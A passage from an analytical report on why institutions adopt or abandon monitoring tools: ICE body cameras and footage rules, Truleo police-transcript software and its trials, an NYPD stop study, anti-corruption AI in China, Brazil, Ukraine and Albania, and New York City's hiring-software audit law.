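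ICE began testing cameras in 2021, and by 2024 officers in five cities had them. President Biden had ordered federal law enforcement agencies to use cameras, but President Trump rescinded the order after returning to office in 2025. That June his administration asked Congress to cut the ICE camera programme's funding by 75% and its staff from 22 to three, according to Reuters' *Trump moved to cut funding for ICE body cameras, pared back oversight* (2026). A former head of ICE's Baltimore office told Reuters that the rollout was already slow under Biden and "died on the vine" under Trump. Congress gave ICE $75 billion in 2025, so money was not the main obstacle.

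The administration also put about 300 employees of three internal oversight offices on paid leave. One of these offices, the detention ombudsman, took more than 11,000 complaints in person in 2023. It received only 285 complaints of all kinds between March and December 2025, when it had a handful of staff left. Cuts like these lower r, the chance that misconduct surfaces by another route, which makes it safer for an agency to do without cameras.

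In September 2025, ICE officers without cameras killed a man during a vehicle stop near Chicago. The following month, a federal judge, Sara Ellis, ordered immigration agents in her district who had cameras to turn them on unless agency policy exempted them. The order did not require agents without cameras to get them. An appeals panel later overturned it, according to NPR's *Minneapolis killings put a focus on use of body cameras* (2026). Because the order also placed broader limits on the use of force, its reversal does not show that the panel objected to the cameras.

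In January 2026, immigration agents killed two US citizens in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. ICE's St. Paul office, which covers the area, had no body cameras. Its director said in written testimony that equipping every ICE agent operating in Minnesota would take about 2,000 cameras and 180 days. But at least three people wore cameras at the scene where Border Patrol agents confronted Pretti. The homeland security secretary said Pretti had brandished a gun and attacked officers, but bystanders' videos contradicted her. The Border Patrol's parent agency, CBP, had still not released its own footage by August.

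In July, ICE officers shot and killed a man in Houston and another in Maine, and again no body camera recorded either shooting. The day after the Maine shooting, ICE began buying $30.9 million of camera equipment, according to MPR News' *ICE will release body camera video* (2026). By early August it had sent cameras to more than half of its field officers, and it said every arrest team would have at least one. The agency gave conflicting dates for equipping everyone else, the end of August and the end of September.

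Congress had provided $20 million for cameras in April, so ICE may have been planning a purchase before the shootings. But the speed of the rollout suggests that the earlier delay was mostly a choice. Because bystanders had phones, a shooting was likely to become public whether or not agents recorded it, and without cameras ICE had no video of its own to answer them. Tom Homan, the White House border czar, said in July that cameras "actually exonerate agents" more than they provide evidence of wrongdoing.

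### Footage in the agency's "best interests"

ICE also decides when to release the footage. Under ICE (2023), officials had to review any recording of a serious injury or a death in custody and speed up its public release, generally within 72 hours. Under its replacement, ICE (2025), they speed up the release only if it is "in the best interests of the agency". A group of senior officials and agency lawyers discusses the footage, the deputy director makes a recommendation, and the director can block publication.

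Both versions let the director withhold footage indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", and both require staff to hide officers' faces, names and badge numbers. Officials previously had to find a reason to withhold footage, but now they have to find that releasing it would benefit ICE before they can release it.

ICE's acting director, David Venturella, objected to the Associated Press's report on this rule. He said it had "mischaracterized" the policy by confusing one provision with ICE's broader authority to release footage (Associated Press, *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras*, 2026). He said the policy protected investigations and privacy, followed federal law and resembled the policies of other federal agencies. The Associated Press replied that it had never said the provision covered every release of footage, and that its report concerned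 serious injuries and deaths.

Venturella is right that the provision is narrow. People can still request footage under the Freedom of Information Act or obtain it through a lawsuit, though both can be slow. But his explanation does not account for the new wording. The 2023 rules already required officials to clear footage with ICE's privacy officer and confirm that releasing it would not interfere with an investigation. The "best interests" test must therefore cover something else, and it is broad enough to include the agency's reputation.

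A police watchdog in Chicago routinely releases footage of shootings within 60 days, while Philadelphia's police rarely release any. Christopher Schneider, a sociologist who studies body cameras, said many forces release footage selectively but few have a written policy of doing so. Stanley (2026), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called ICE's rule "exactly the opposite" of one that would make cameras useful for oversight.

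Many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. If the public reacts the same way, an agency that publishes only flattering videos may still improve its image.

### Software that reads the transcripts

Truleo, a Chicago company, sells software that reviews all of a department's footage. Such programs transcribe the audio, correct errors in the transcript, and then search it for words and patterns, such as profanity, threats or an explanation of why the officer stopped someone. Truleo gives each interaction a professionalism score and alerts supervisors to "risk events", including possible uses of force and policy violations.

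Truleo does not analyse video images, so it could miss an officer who hits someone without saying anything. Its scoring can also be crude. An officer earns points for using more than 25 words to explain something, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*. But the system can cover far more footage than human reviewers, and the police in Alameda, California, pay only $36,000 a year for it. About 30 agencies were using it in 2024.

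The software makes cameras riskier for the officers who wear them because it greatly raises the chance that somebody notices what the cameras have already recorded. Governments have similarly tried to find corrupt officials by searching existing records. Police chiefs can plead ignorance of what is in unwatched footage, but the software removes that excuse. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, says of such chiefs, "If they want to know, they can know."

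It matters a lot who receives the alerts. Truleo sends them to the police, and Tassone told MIT Technology Review that the company does not know what departments do with them. Defence lawyers use a similar program, JusticeText. In a Wisconsin sexual assault case, it helped a lawyer who had 40 hours of footage find a recording of an investigator telling a witness that he didn't want something "on record". The judge dismissed the case because the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defence.

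### Three departments that stopped

Vallejo, California, hired Truleo in 2021 under a reformist police chief, Shawny Williams. The police union voted no confidence in him as the work began. In January 2022 its lawyers sent him a grievance and a cease-and-desist notice, objecting that he had introduced the software without consulting the union, according to emails reviewed by Open Vallejo, a local newsroom.

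Williams's deputy, Jason Ta, oversaw the project. In May, Ta told a Truleo executive that the union was "not fond of the idea". He stopped answering the company's emails in September. In late October, a Truleo representative reminded him that supervisors had not reviewed some events the software had flagged, and he replied that he would look soon. Less than a week later he became interim chief, and a month after that he cancelled the contract.

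A Truleo employee told a civil rights lawyer that Ta had cancelled the software because it was exposing unprofessional officers. Truleo had just lost a customer, so its account may be self-serving. The city did not comment. But the emails show that the union objected, that Ta knew, and that supervisors had left alerts unread before he cancelled.

The Seattle police department began using Truleo in 2021 without telling its officers. As of December 2022, it planned to renew the contract for two more years, according to records obtained by Open Vallejo (2023). In January 2023, a police car struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. A body camera recorded Daniel Auderer, the police union's vice president, joking about her death on the phone with the union's president, Mike Solan.

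Solan learned about the software less than two weeks later. He said that he was "irate" and complained to the police chief in person, and that the department ended the contract that same day. The official cancellation is dated 7 February 2023. The department instead attributed its decision to reactions to news coverage in which the ACLU of Washington had raised concerns about civilians' privacy.

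There is no evidence that Solan wanted to hide the phone call, although the timing looks suspicious. Auderer later said he hadn't known that his camera was recording. MIT Technology Review reports that Truleo flagged the call, while Open Vallejo reports only that it might have. According to the department, an employee found the video "in the routine course of business". Seattle's city council later set aside $250,000 for the software, but NHPR reported in 2024 that the department had not resumed using it.

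Aurora, Colorado, paid Truleo $250,000 for one year and let the contract lapse in March 2024. The city's reasons are unclear, and there is no documented union campaign like those in Vallejo and Seattle. The price may have been reason enough, along with the time supervisors need to review the additional cases such a tool produces.

### Other reasons to object

Some people may object to the software without wanting to hide misconduct. Body cameras record victims, witnesses and people in their own homes, and police could use a searchable archive of transcripts to investigate these people as well as officers. Truleo says it separates officers' speech from civilians' and removes identifying details, but this reduces the risk only if departments can't easily reverse it. Seattle's police union said it shared the ACLU's privacy concerns, but it complained mainly that the department had been "spying"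 on officers and should have negotiated first.

Accuracy is also a fair concern, because an officer could face discipline over a mistranscribed word or a remark taken out of context. Rob Voigt, a linguist who studies police footage, told MIT Technology Review that even deciding whether something is a threat is "really complicated" for a computer. Vallejo's officers complained about inaccuracies, and their union president thought the city should focus on pay, staffing and leadership instead of software.

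A supervisor who watches each flagged clip before acting on it can catch many errors, and a department can negotiate with its union before it switches the system on. Neither step helps if officers mainly object to being watched at all. Tassone blames the cancellations in Vallejo and Seattle on chiefs who failed to explain the benefits to their unions. He says the software works best where officers can see their own scores, and some officers in the trials liked its impartiality.

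Chiefs who keep the software tend to describe it as a way to praise officers. Alameda's chief uses it to send compliments, and Castle Shannon's says he wants to find his officers "doing something right". This reassurance lowers L, the loss an officer expects from a bad finding, and may be why officers accept the software. But a department that uses it mainly for praise may pay less attention to misconduct.

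*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars, recommends independent testing and democratic approval before departments use the software. It also argues that footage should belong to the public, because the software is unlikely to reach its potential while only the police control the data.

### What happened when officers knew about the software

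Researchers led by Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina tested Truleo in Aurora and at the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers between July and December 2023, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The newspaper obtained the results months after the city dropped the software.

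In Richland County, highly professional behaviour nearly doubled among deputies who could interact with the system. The published paper, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), reports improvements in two randomised trials. Substandard conduct fell significantly in a department under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. In an agency without outside oversight, officers had more highly professional interactions instead. The researchers think the institutional setting shaped the effect, but one agency of each kind is too few to be sure.

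Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately following the software's rules. This matters more for the points awarded for long explanations, which an officer can earn by padding a sentence, than for insults, because the public benefits when an officer stops swearing for any reason.

The Arizona trial found weaker evidence of improvement. Researchers assigned officers in two small departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo earned more high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. Some analyses that combined the two departments also found a fall, but those results were sensitive to corrections for the number of outcomes tested. Such corrections are necessary because, at the usual 5% threshold,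 20 independent tests of a tool with no effect will produce about one "significant" result by chance.

Truleo's own case study of Alameda is more favorable, reporting a 36% fall in use of force. The independent trials make it plausible that the software improves how officers speak, but the evidence that it reduces force is weak. The trials also don't show whether the effect would last if officers learned that supervisors were ignoring the alerts, as supervisors in Vallejo did.

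### A court-approved search of New York footage

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has had less freedom to refuse this kind of review. In 2013 a federal court found that its officers were stopping people without reasonable suspicion and targeting them by race. The court ordered reforms that included body cameras, and appointed an independent monitor. In 2021 the court approved a study of the footage by researchers affiliated with Stanford University, including Voigt. The current monitor, Denerstein, submitted the results to the court in *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026).

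The study looked for undocumented stops. A New York officer who detains someone needs reasonable suspicion and must file a report. If the officer logs the encounter as a conversation that the person was free to leave, supervisors have no stop report to check. In 2024, the monitor's team found that about 41% of the stops it confirmed on video lacked the required paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the share had fallen to 27%.

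Finding these stops by hand is slow. The NYPD recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, while the monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter. The researchers trained software on transcripts of encounters that retired judges or the monitor's experts had already classified. In test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the software distinguished properly documented stops from lesser encounters with 91% accuracy. It was right 73% of the time on the harder task of spotting undocumented stops. The automatic transcripts contained about 31 errors per 100 words, so better transcription might improve both figures.

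The researchers then simulated an audit using 1,156 recordings that the monitor's team had already reviewed. Officers had labelled all of them as lesser encounters, but the team had found 216 undocumented stops, or 18.7%. The software ranked the recordings by how closely the language resembled that of a stop. Of the top 300, about a quarter of the total, 109 (36.3%) were undocumented stops, just over half of the 216. A random sample of 300 would have contained about 56.

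The other half were spread across the remaining 856 recordings. The software may have missed many of them because the evidence was visual, such as several officers surrounding someone without ordering him to stay. The researchers recommend that the monitor also keep reviewing a random sample, because reviewing only the most suspicious recordings can't show whether undocumented stops are becoming more or less common.

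The researchers' citywide estimate of 5,490 near-certain undocumented stops a month is less convincing because it uses the wrong percentage. The seven highest-ranked recordings were all undocumented stops, and the researchers treat these seven as the top 3% of recordings. They then apply that 3% to the 183,000 low-level recordings that officers made each month in 2025. But seven is 3% of the 216 undocumented stops and only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings, so the same method should give about 1,100 a month. Even that is a rough guess from seven cases, and undocumented stops were rarer in an earlier, broader sample of low-level encounters.

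### What court supervision changed

The court's involvement gave outsiders access to the footage and kept the department from cancelling the project when it became uncomfortable. The researchers used the judgments of retired judges and the monitor's experts, who did not have to work with the officers afterwards. The results went to the monitor and then into a public court file. When the NYPD tried Truleo on about 1,000 officers in a pilot that began in 2023, the alerts went to the department itself.

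Something similar happened in Oakland, California, where a legal settlement required the police to analyse their stops by race. The department had used cameras for about five years before its federal monitor sought help from Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist who also worked on the New York study. Nobody there had thought to use the footage for that analysis, according to Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach*. Eberhardt's team later found that an officer's first 45 words could help predict whether a traffic stop would end in a search, handcuffing or an arrest.

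Outside supervision of a police department does not protect a tool that the department controls. Aurora was under a consent decree when it let its Truleo contract lapse, and the decree evidently did not require it to keep the software. In New York, the court had approved the study, but the researchers still depended on the NYPD to match some recordings to its records. Data restrictions also made transcription so awkward that several professional transcribers declined the work. The results arrived five years after the court's approval.

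The court has also had limited success getting the department to act on what reviewers find. In the second quarter of 2025, NYPD supervisors judged 2% of stops and 4% of searches unlawful, while the monitor's team put the figures at 9% and 23%. The department's own quality reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024. Only eight led to a formal penalty from a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment on the officer's record. In February 2025 the police commissioner told the department it could not let officers keep repeating the same errors "without consequence", but it is not yet clear whether her order has changed how supervisors respond to those errors.

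## Software that searches for corrupt officials

Corrupt officials often leave traces in existing records, such as land registers, bank accounts and lists of winning bidders. Some governments use software that links these records and flags officials whose finances or contracts look suspicious. Officials can resist by refusing to supply data or pressing for the project to end. Whoever runs the software also decides whose records it searches.

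### How the software finds a suspect

Suppose a county official supervises road contracts. A building firm wins one, and two months later the official's brother-in-law buys an expensive flat. The procurement office has a record of the contract, the land registry has the sale, and the household register shows how the two men are related. Each record looks ordinary on its own. The software links the records by name and identity number, maps who is connected to whom, and scores the combination. If the score exceeds a threshold, the case goes to an investigator.

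Many of these programs learn from examples which combinations are suspicious. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025) reviews such tools for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre in Norway. It describes how 20 experts helped train DOZORRO, a Ukrainian system that scores public tenders. The experts marked which of about 3,500 tenders were risky, without seeing the sums involved or which agency was buying.

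Other systems learn from past punishments, which can bias their results. Brazil's MARA gives civil servants individual corruption scores based on earlier convictions. Critics object that its data cover only people who were caught, many of them in agencies with strong internal oversight. An agency that never investigated anyone would contribute no examples of corruption, so its staff would tend to receive low scores.

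False alarms are also common when most officials are honest. In a county with 10,000 officials, 200 of whom take bribes, software that flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones would produce 180 correct alerts and 490 false ones. Nearly three quarters of the people flagged would be innocent. Raising the threshold for an alert would spare some of these innocent people but miss more of the corrupt officials. An alert can therefore justify a closer look at an official, but it is seldom enough to justify punishment.

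### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal disciplinary bodies developed a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The public account of it comes from one article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (Chen, 2019), in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chen's sources were researchers and officials involved in the project, all but one of them unnamed. None of the local governments Chen asked for comment replied. Resimić's review cites the same article, so it does not independently confirm the story.

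According to Chen, the system could search more than 150 protected databases held by central and local governments. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract by a relative or friend. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for. Party disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling unusual entries by hand to train it.

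Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for embezzlement, abuse of power, nepotism and similar misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said the main aim was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. He said his office used the results only "as reference" and checked them before acting.

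Chen gives no figure for false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether 8,721 is a large number. His article mentions an estimate that China had disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees since 2012. The system ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country, and 1% of 1.4 million is 14,000. The comparison is rough, because these were relatively poor and isolated places that may have had fewer officials than average, but ordinary investigations might have caught many of the same people.

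### Why local governments may have switched it off

By 2019 the local governments of Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had stopped using Zero Trust. Zhang said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under "enormous pressure". The researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

Chen suggests that corrupt officials wanted to get rid of a system that could catch them. The project's history gives this some support. One researcher said the team had kept the trial small to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county, in Jiangxi province, said no officials there were willing to hand over the necessary data, though they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Local leaders who had a say in ending the project were probably among those whose records it could search.

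But Chen's sources offer only a much milder explanation for the three closures. One researcher said the governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The closures may also have had other reasons, such as cost or the end of a trial period.

Officials in Xiushui also questioned the system's access to sensitive databases because no law or regulation authorised it. An official with something to hide might well raise this objection, but it was also a legitimate concern. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese law professor was still calling for clearer limits on investigators' use of data and strict compliance with the country's privacy law.

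The software's results were also hard to use as evidence. A researcher told Chen that the system was usually right but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. A disciplinary office that receives a name without reasons has to build the case itself, and a wrongly accused official has nothing specific to rebut. Resimić reports a related problem in Britain, where apparent shortcomings in an AI tool used by the Serious Fraud Office led people to question past convictions.

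Self-protection probably played some part in the closures, but Chen's evidence cannot separate it from these other motives. The evidence does show that local governments could leave, a choice Beijing had not given cities over their air-pollution monitors.

### AI checks on public bidding

Beijing has since given AI a more official role in fighting corruption. In February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and seven other agencies issued guidelines for using AI in public bidding. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, AI tools should flag irregularities in tender documents and supervise the committees that choose the winners. They should also look for signs of bid-rigging and pass them to the authorities that enforce discipline and the law.

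This search is narrower than Zero Trust's. Bidders and buyers already submit these documents to the government, so the privacy objection is weaker than for an official's savings or his relatives' cars. The guidelines also come from national agencies, which should make it harder for a county to object that nobody has authorised the software. Local governments may still not use it as intended, and the guidelines may leave them some room to avoid using it.

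State television had already publicised a success from Zhejiang, a rich coastal province. In January 2025 an anti-corruption agency there detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. Investigators found that bidders had paid him hundreds of thousands of yuan to act as a middleman and bribe members of the review committees. In November a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

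Wang Rongfei, who works for a local anti-corruption agency, said there were too many tenders for his colleagues to check them all. The software gave them leads to follow. This seems a sensible use, because the investigators still had to prove the bribery by other means. But a documentary made to publicise the campaign is unlikely to dwell on leads that produced nothing, so the case is little evidence of how often the software is right.

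Disciplinary bodies have also begun using general-purpose language models. In March 2025 investigators in Suihua, a city in the northeast, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to analyse old-age subsidies. They found payments to three dead people and then uncovered collusion by officials and others, according to Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

### Searches that stop below the top

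In all of these Chinese cases, superiors use the tool on their subordinates, which makes adoption easy to explain. In the inequality from the first section, q is the chance of being exposed and L is the loss from being exposed. Both are close to zero for a leader who decides whose records the software searches, while V may be large because the leader learns what subordinates are hiding and gains credit for fighting corruption. The subordinates bear the risk, and it was they who resisted Zero Trust.

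Beijing does punish senior people. Kam cites a count of 56 high-ranking officials put under investigation in the campaign's recent phase, and those brought down include former ministers of defence, justice and agriculture. Investigators also used data analysis against Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, who had moved more than 83% of his illicit gains abroad. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for bribery.

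Yang, though, describes the analysis as helping investigators trace Li's connections with business partners and subordinates, not as picking out a powerful man whom nobody had thought to investigate. The leadership can still decide which senior officials to pursue, and several of the fallen ministers faced accusations of political disloyalty as well as corruption. Nobody outside the party can run the same search on its leaders or check which alerts they chose to ignore.

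A dishonest superior could also use the discretion built into Zero Trust. One of the project's computer scientists told Chen that after an alert, a superior could contact the official and help him avoid worse mistakes. The superior could just as easily warn a friend and report a rival, and both officials would then have reason to stay loyal. Chen reports no case of this, but a superior who controlled the record could do it. Kam warns that AI could centralise power while making the anti-corruption campaign more efficient.

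### Tools in the hands of outsiders

In Brazil, a bot called Alice checks public procurement for signs of corruption, which lets auditors intervene before an agency awards a contract. According to Resimić, the Office of the Comptroller General developed it. That office audits federal ministries, but it is part of the executive and the president appoints its head. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the executive on behalf of Congress, has also adopted Alice. Congress chooses most of the court's members, so a president would find it harder to stop the court's searches than the comptroller's.

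Rosie, another Brazilian program, is unusual because it searches for misconduct by members of Congress. Activists built it to read members' expense claims and flag oddities, such as a member who appears to have been in two places at once. It posts these oddities on X, where citizens can confirm them and the member can reply. Spending on meal claims fell by about 10% after the launch, but that does not prove Rosie caused the fall, and some of the evidence comes from the activists.

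Ukraine's DOZORRO also belongs to an outside group, the Ukrainian branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. In July 2025 its team analysed 165 procurement procedures and found violations in 89, most often inflated prices. By the group's own count, its requests to buyers and its work with law enforcement prevented about €2.7 million of wasteful spending in the first half of that year.

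Outsiders can keep searching when a government wants them to stop, but they depend on the data it publishes. Rosie can read a politician's restaurant receipts but not his bank statements. DOZORRO works because Ukraine puts its tenders in a central database. Zero Trust could search far more revealing records, but only while the officials who held them cooperated.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI avatar called Diella would be his minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would oversee bidding and assess each submission independently. Rama promised that with its help corruption would disappear completely from public tenders.

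Diella had begun that January as a chatbot developed by the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital services and answers to the prime minister. Koha, a news outlet in Kosovo, reports that the agency also controls Diella. The executive therefore planned to check its own purchases with a tool that it had built and could alter or switch off. An audit court using the same software would have had less to lose from the results.

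More than a year later, Diella's promised role in checking tenders is still mostly a plan. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (AI in public procurement), the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in September 2026 that the government aimed to start using AI in procurement by the following autumn. In November Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system.

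Diella would oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It would also draw on more than 40 public registers to compile a file on each business. But people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (The new model of centralised procurement), an account of his speech by the government's Media and Information Agency.

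Keeping people in charge is prudent, since a flawed program could misjudge many bids before anyone noticed, but it also lets an official overrule the software to favour a friend. Outsiders could catch this only if they knew which recommendations officials had rejected and who had set the program's criteria. Resimić warns of "algorithmic capture", in which powerful people manipulate the design of a procurement system once and benefit for years.

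### The case against the agency's leaders

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, obtained house arrest orders for AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. They suspect both women of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's contracts.

*Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that the investigation grew from 12 tenders to 19, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated prices to benefit companies connected to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. They also allege that rivals who challenged the tenders faced threats and violence, and that one businessman was detained and threatened to pressure him to drop a challenge. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested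 Agasi in August.

Prosecutors in the case have since also accused Vlora Hyseni, the former head of the state intelligence service, of corruption and money laundering. According to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026), they suspect that Agasi's companies sent money to businesses linked to her brothers in return for information and support.

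Karçanaj was still under investigation, and no court had ruled on the accusations against her, when Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (Former AKSHI director reports to SPAK) appeared on 3 November 2026. The High Court had lifted her house arrest after an appeal, but she had to report to the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country.

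Rama has called AKSHI a success story and said there was a rush to arrest Karçanaj, according to BalkanWeb, an Albanian news site. In his November speech he also defended the country's wider record. Contracts negotiated without prior publication fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, and 23% of contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are encouraging, but they wouldn't reveal the kind of scheme prosecutors describe, because a tender can attract several bids and still have a winner chosen in advance.

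The reported accusations concern AKSHI's purchases, not tampering with Diella. They still bear on whether the public should trust Diella, because the people accused of fixing tenders ran the agency that built it. Diella might also have missed the alleged scheme. Some of the contracts were state secrets, which it could not have read without access to classified files, and threats against rival bidders would not appear in the paperwork.

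Prosecutors searched phones and traced payments instead. In October 2025 the same office had also indicted the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, then the highest-ranking serving official under investigation, over a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). The prosecutors' office, which the prime minister does not run, is therefore Albania's best-tested check on powerful people.

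### How widely governments use these tools

Most evidence for anti-corruption software is about how well it predicts risks in existing data. One academic model identified more than 85% of politically connected firms in the Czech Republic from their financial and industry data. Such results show that the software can find patterns, but not that an agency used it or punished anyone as a result.

Governments use some tools to find risky tenders or suspicious payments. Peru's financial investigators, for example, referred twice as many cases to prosecutors with the help of Inspector AI. Use in investigations is much rarer. Resimić cites surveys in which real-world applications were still limited, particularly in the public sector, and the return on investment was unclear. Secrecy makes a full count difficult, although some governments now list their AI systems in public registers.

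This software is most often used for routine tasks such as turning PDFs into spreadsheets or extracting names and dates from thousands of pages. These uses can save investigators a lot of time without identifying suspects. Tools that flag suspects need reliable data from several agencies and staff who can act on the alerts. Corrupt officials may learn what triggers an alert and change their behaviour, or sell that knowledge to bidders.

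The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to start with low-risk tasks, where mistakes do less harm. It also recommends that people have the final say over sensitive decisions, that the accused be able to challenge those decisions, and that agencies document how they obtained AI-generated evidence. These precautions should reduce false accusations, but they may also lead governments to use the software on powerful officials last. Zero Trust's developers, for example, kept it in poor counties far from the centres of power.

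## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to sort job applications. New York City requires them to have some of this software audited every year for racial and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use it. The law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and was the first of its kind in the world. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and few have published anything. The city agency that enforces the law has seldom checked on those that haven't.

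### What an employer has to do

Suppose a bank uses a program to score CVs and interviews the applicants with the highest scores. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules, the bank can use the program only if the program has had a bias audit within the past year. The bank must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the program and which qualifications and characteristics the program assesses. It can do this with a notice on its jobs page.

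The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 does not require the bank to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

The auditor cannot be someone who helped develop or distribute the software, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to hire theirs.

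A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost nearly $550,000.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's members that the software selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

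Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American discrimination law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is grounds to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a program scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

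Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In another of the city's examples, the software selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

If the software gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss serious bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1, yet a bank that interviews only the top ten will interview no women. An auditor may look beyond the required calculation and notice this, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide what evidence to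 collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, defined this phrase narrowly. Under the agency's rules, the law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.

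If the bank gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a recruiter's assessment and the applicant's references 30% each, the law applies. If it instead gives the recruiter's assessment 40% and the software's score 30%, it no longer needs an audit, even though it is using the same program on the same applicants.

Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the bank does not have to tell anyone that it has decided the law doesn't apply. Exemptions also weakened the monitoring in Udaipur, but there a supervisor had to accept the nurse's excuse. New York's law is more lenient because it lets the monitored employer excuse itself.

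### A search of 391 employers

Early searches for published audits found very few. In September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported that five companies had public results. Wright and colleagues ran a much larger search that autumn, described in *Null Compliance* (2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

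Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Only 11 had posted both. The documents were hard to find even for students who knew what to look for, because employers put them in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of other legal statements.

The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. In addition, 124 of the employers had no openings in New York at the time. Even among the 267 that did, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices, or about one of each for every 20 employers.

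The 95% of employers with no published report were not necessarily breaking the law, according to Wright and colleagues. An employer might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit with bad results that it prefers not to publish. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

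As in Dye's model, outsiders therefore can't be sure that an employer that publishes no audit is hiding a bad result. The law was supposed to remove this uncertainty, but employers can still choose to maintain it.

### Why the published results look good

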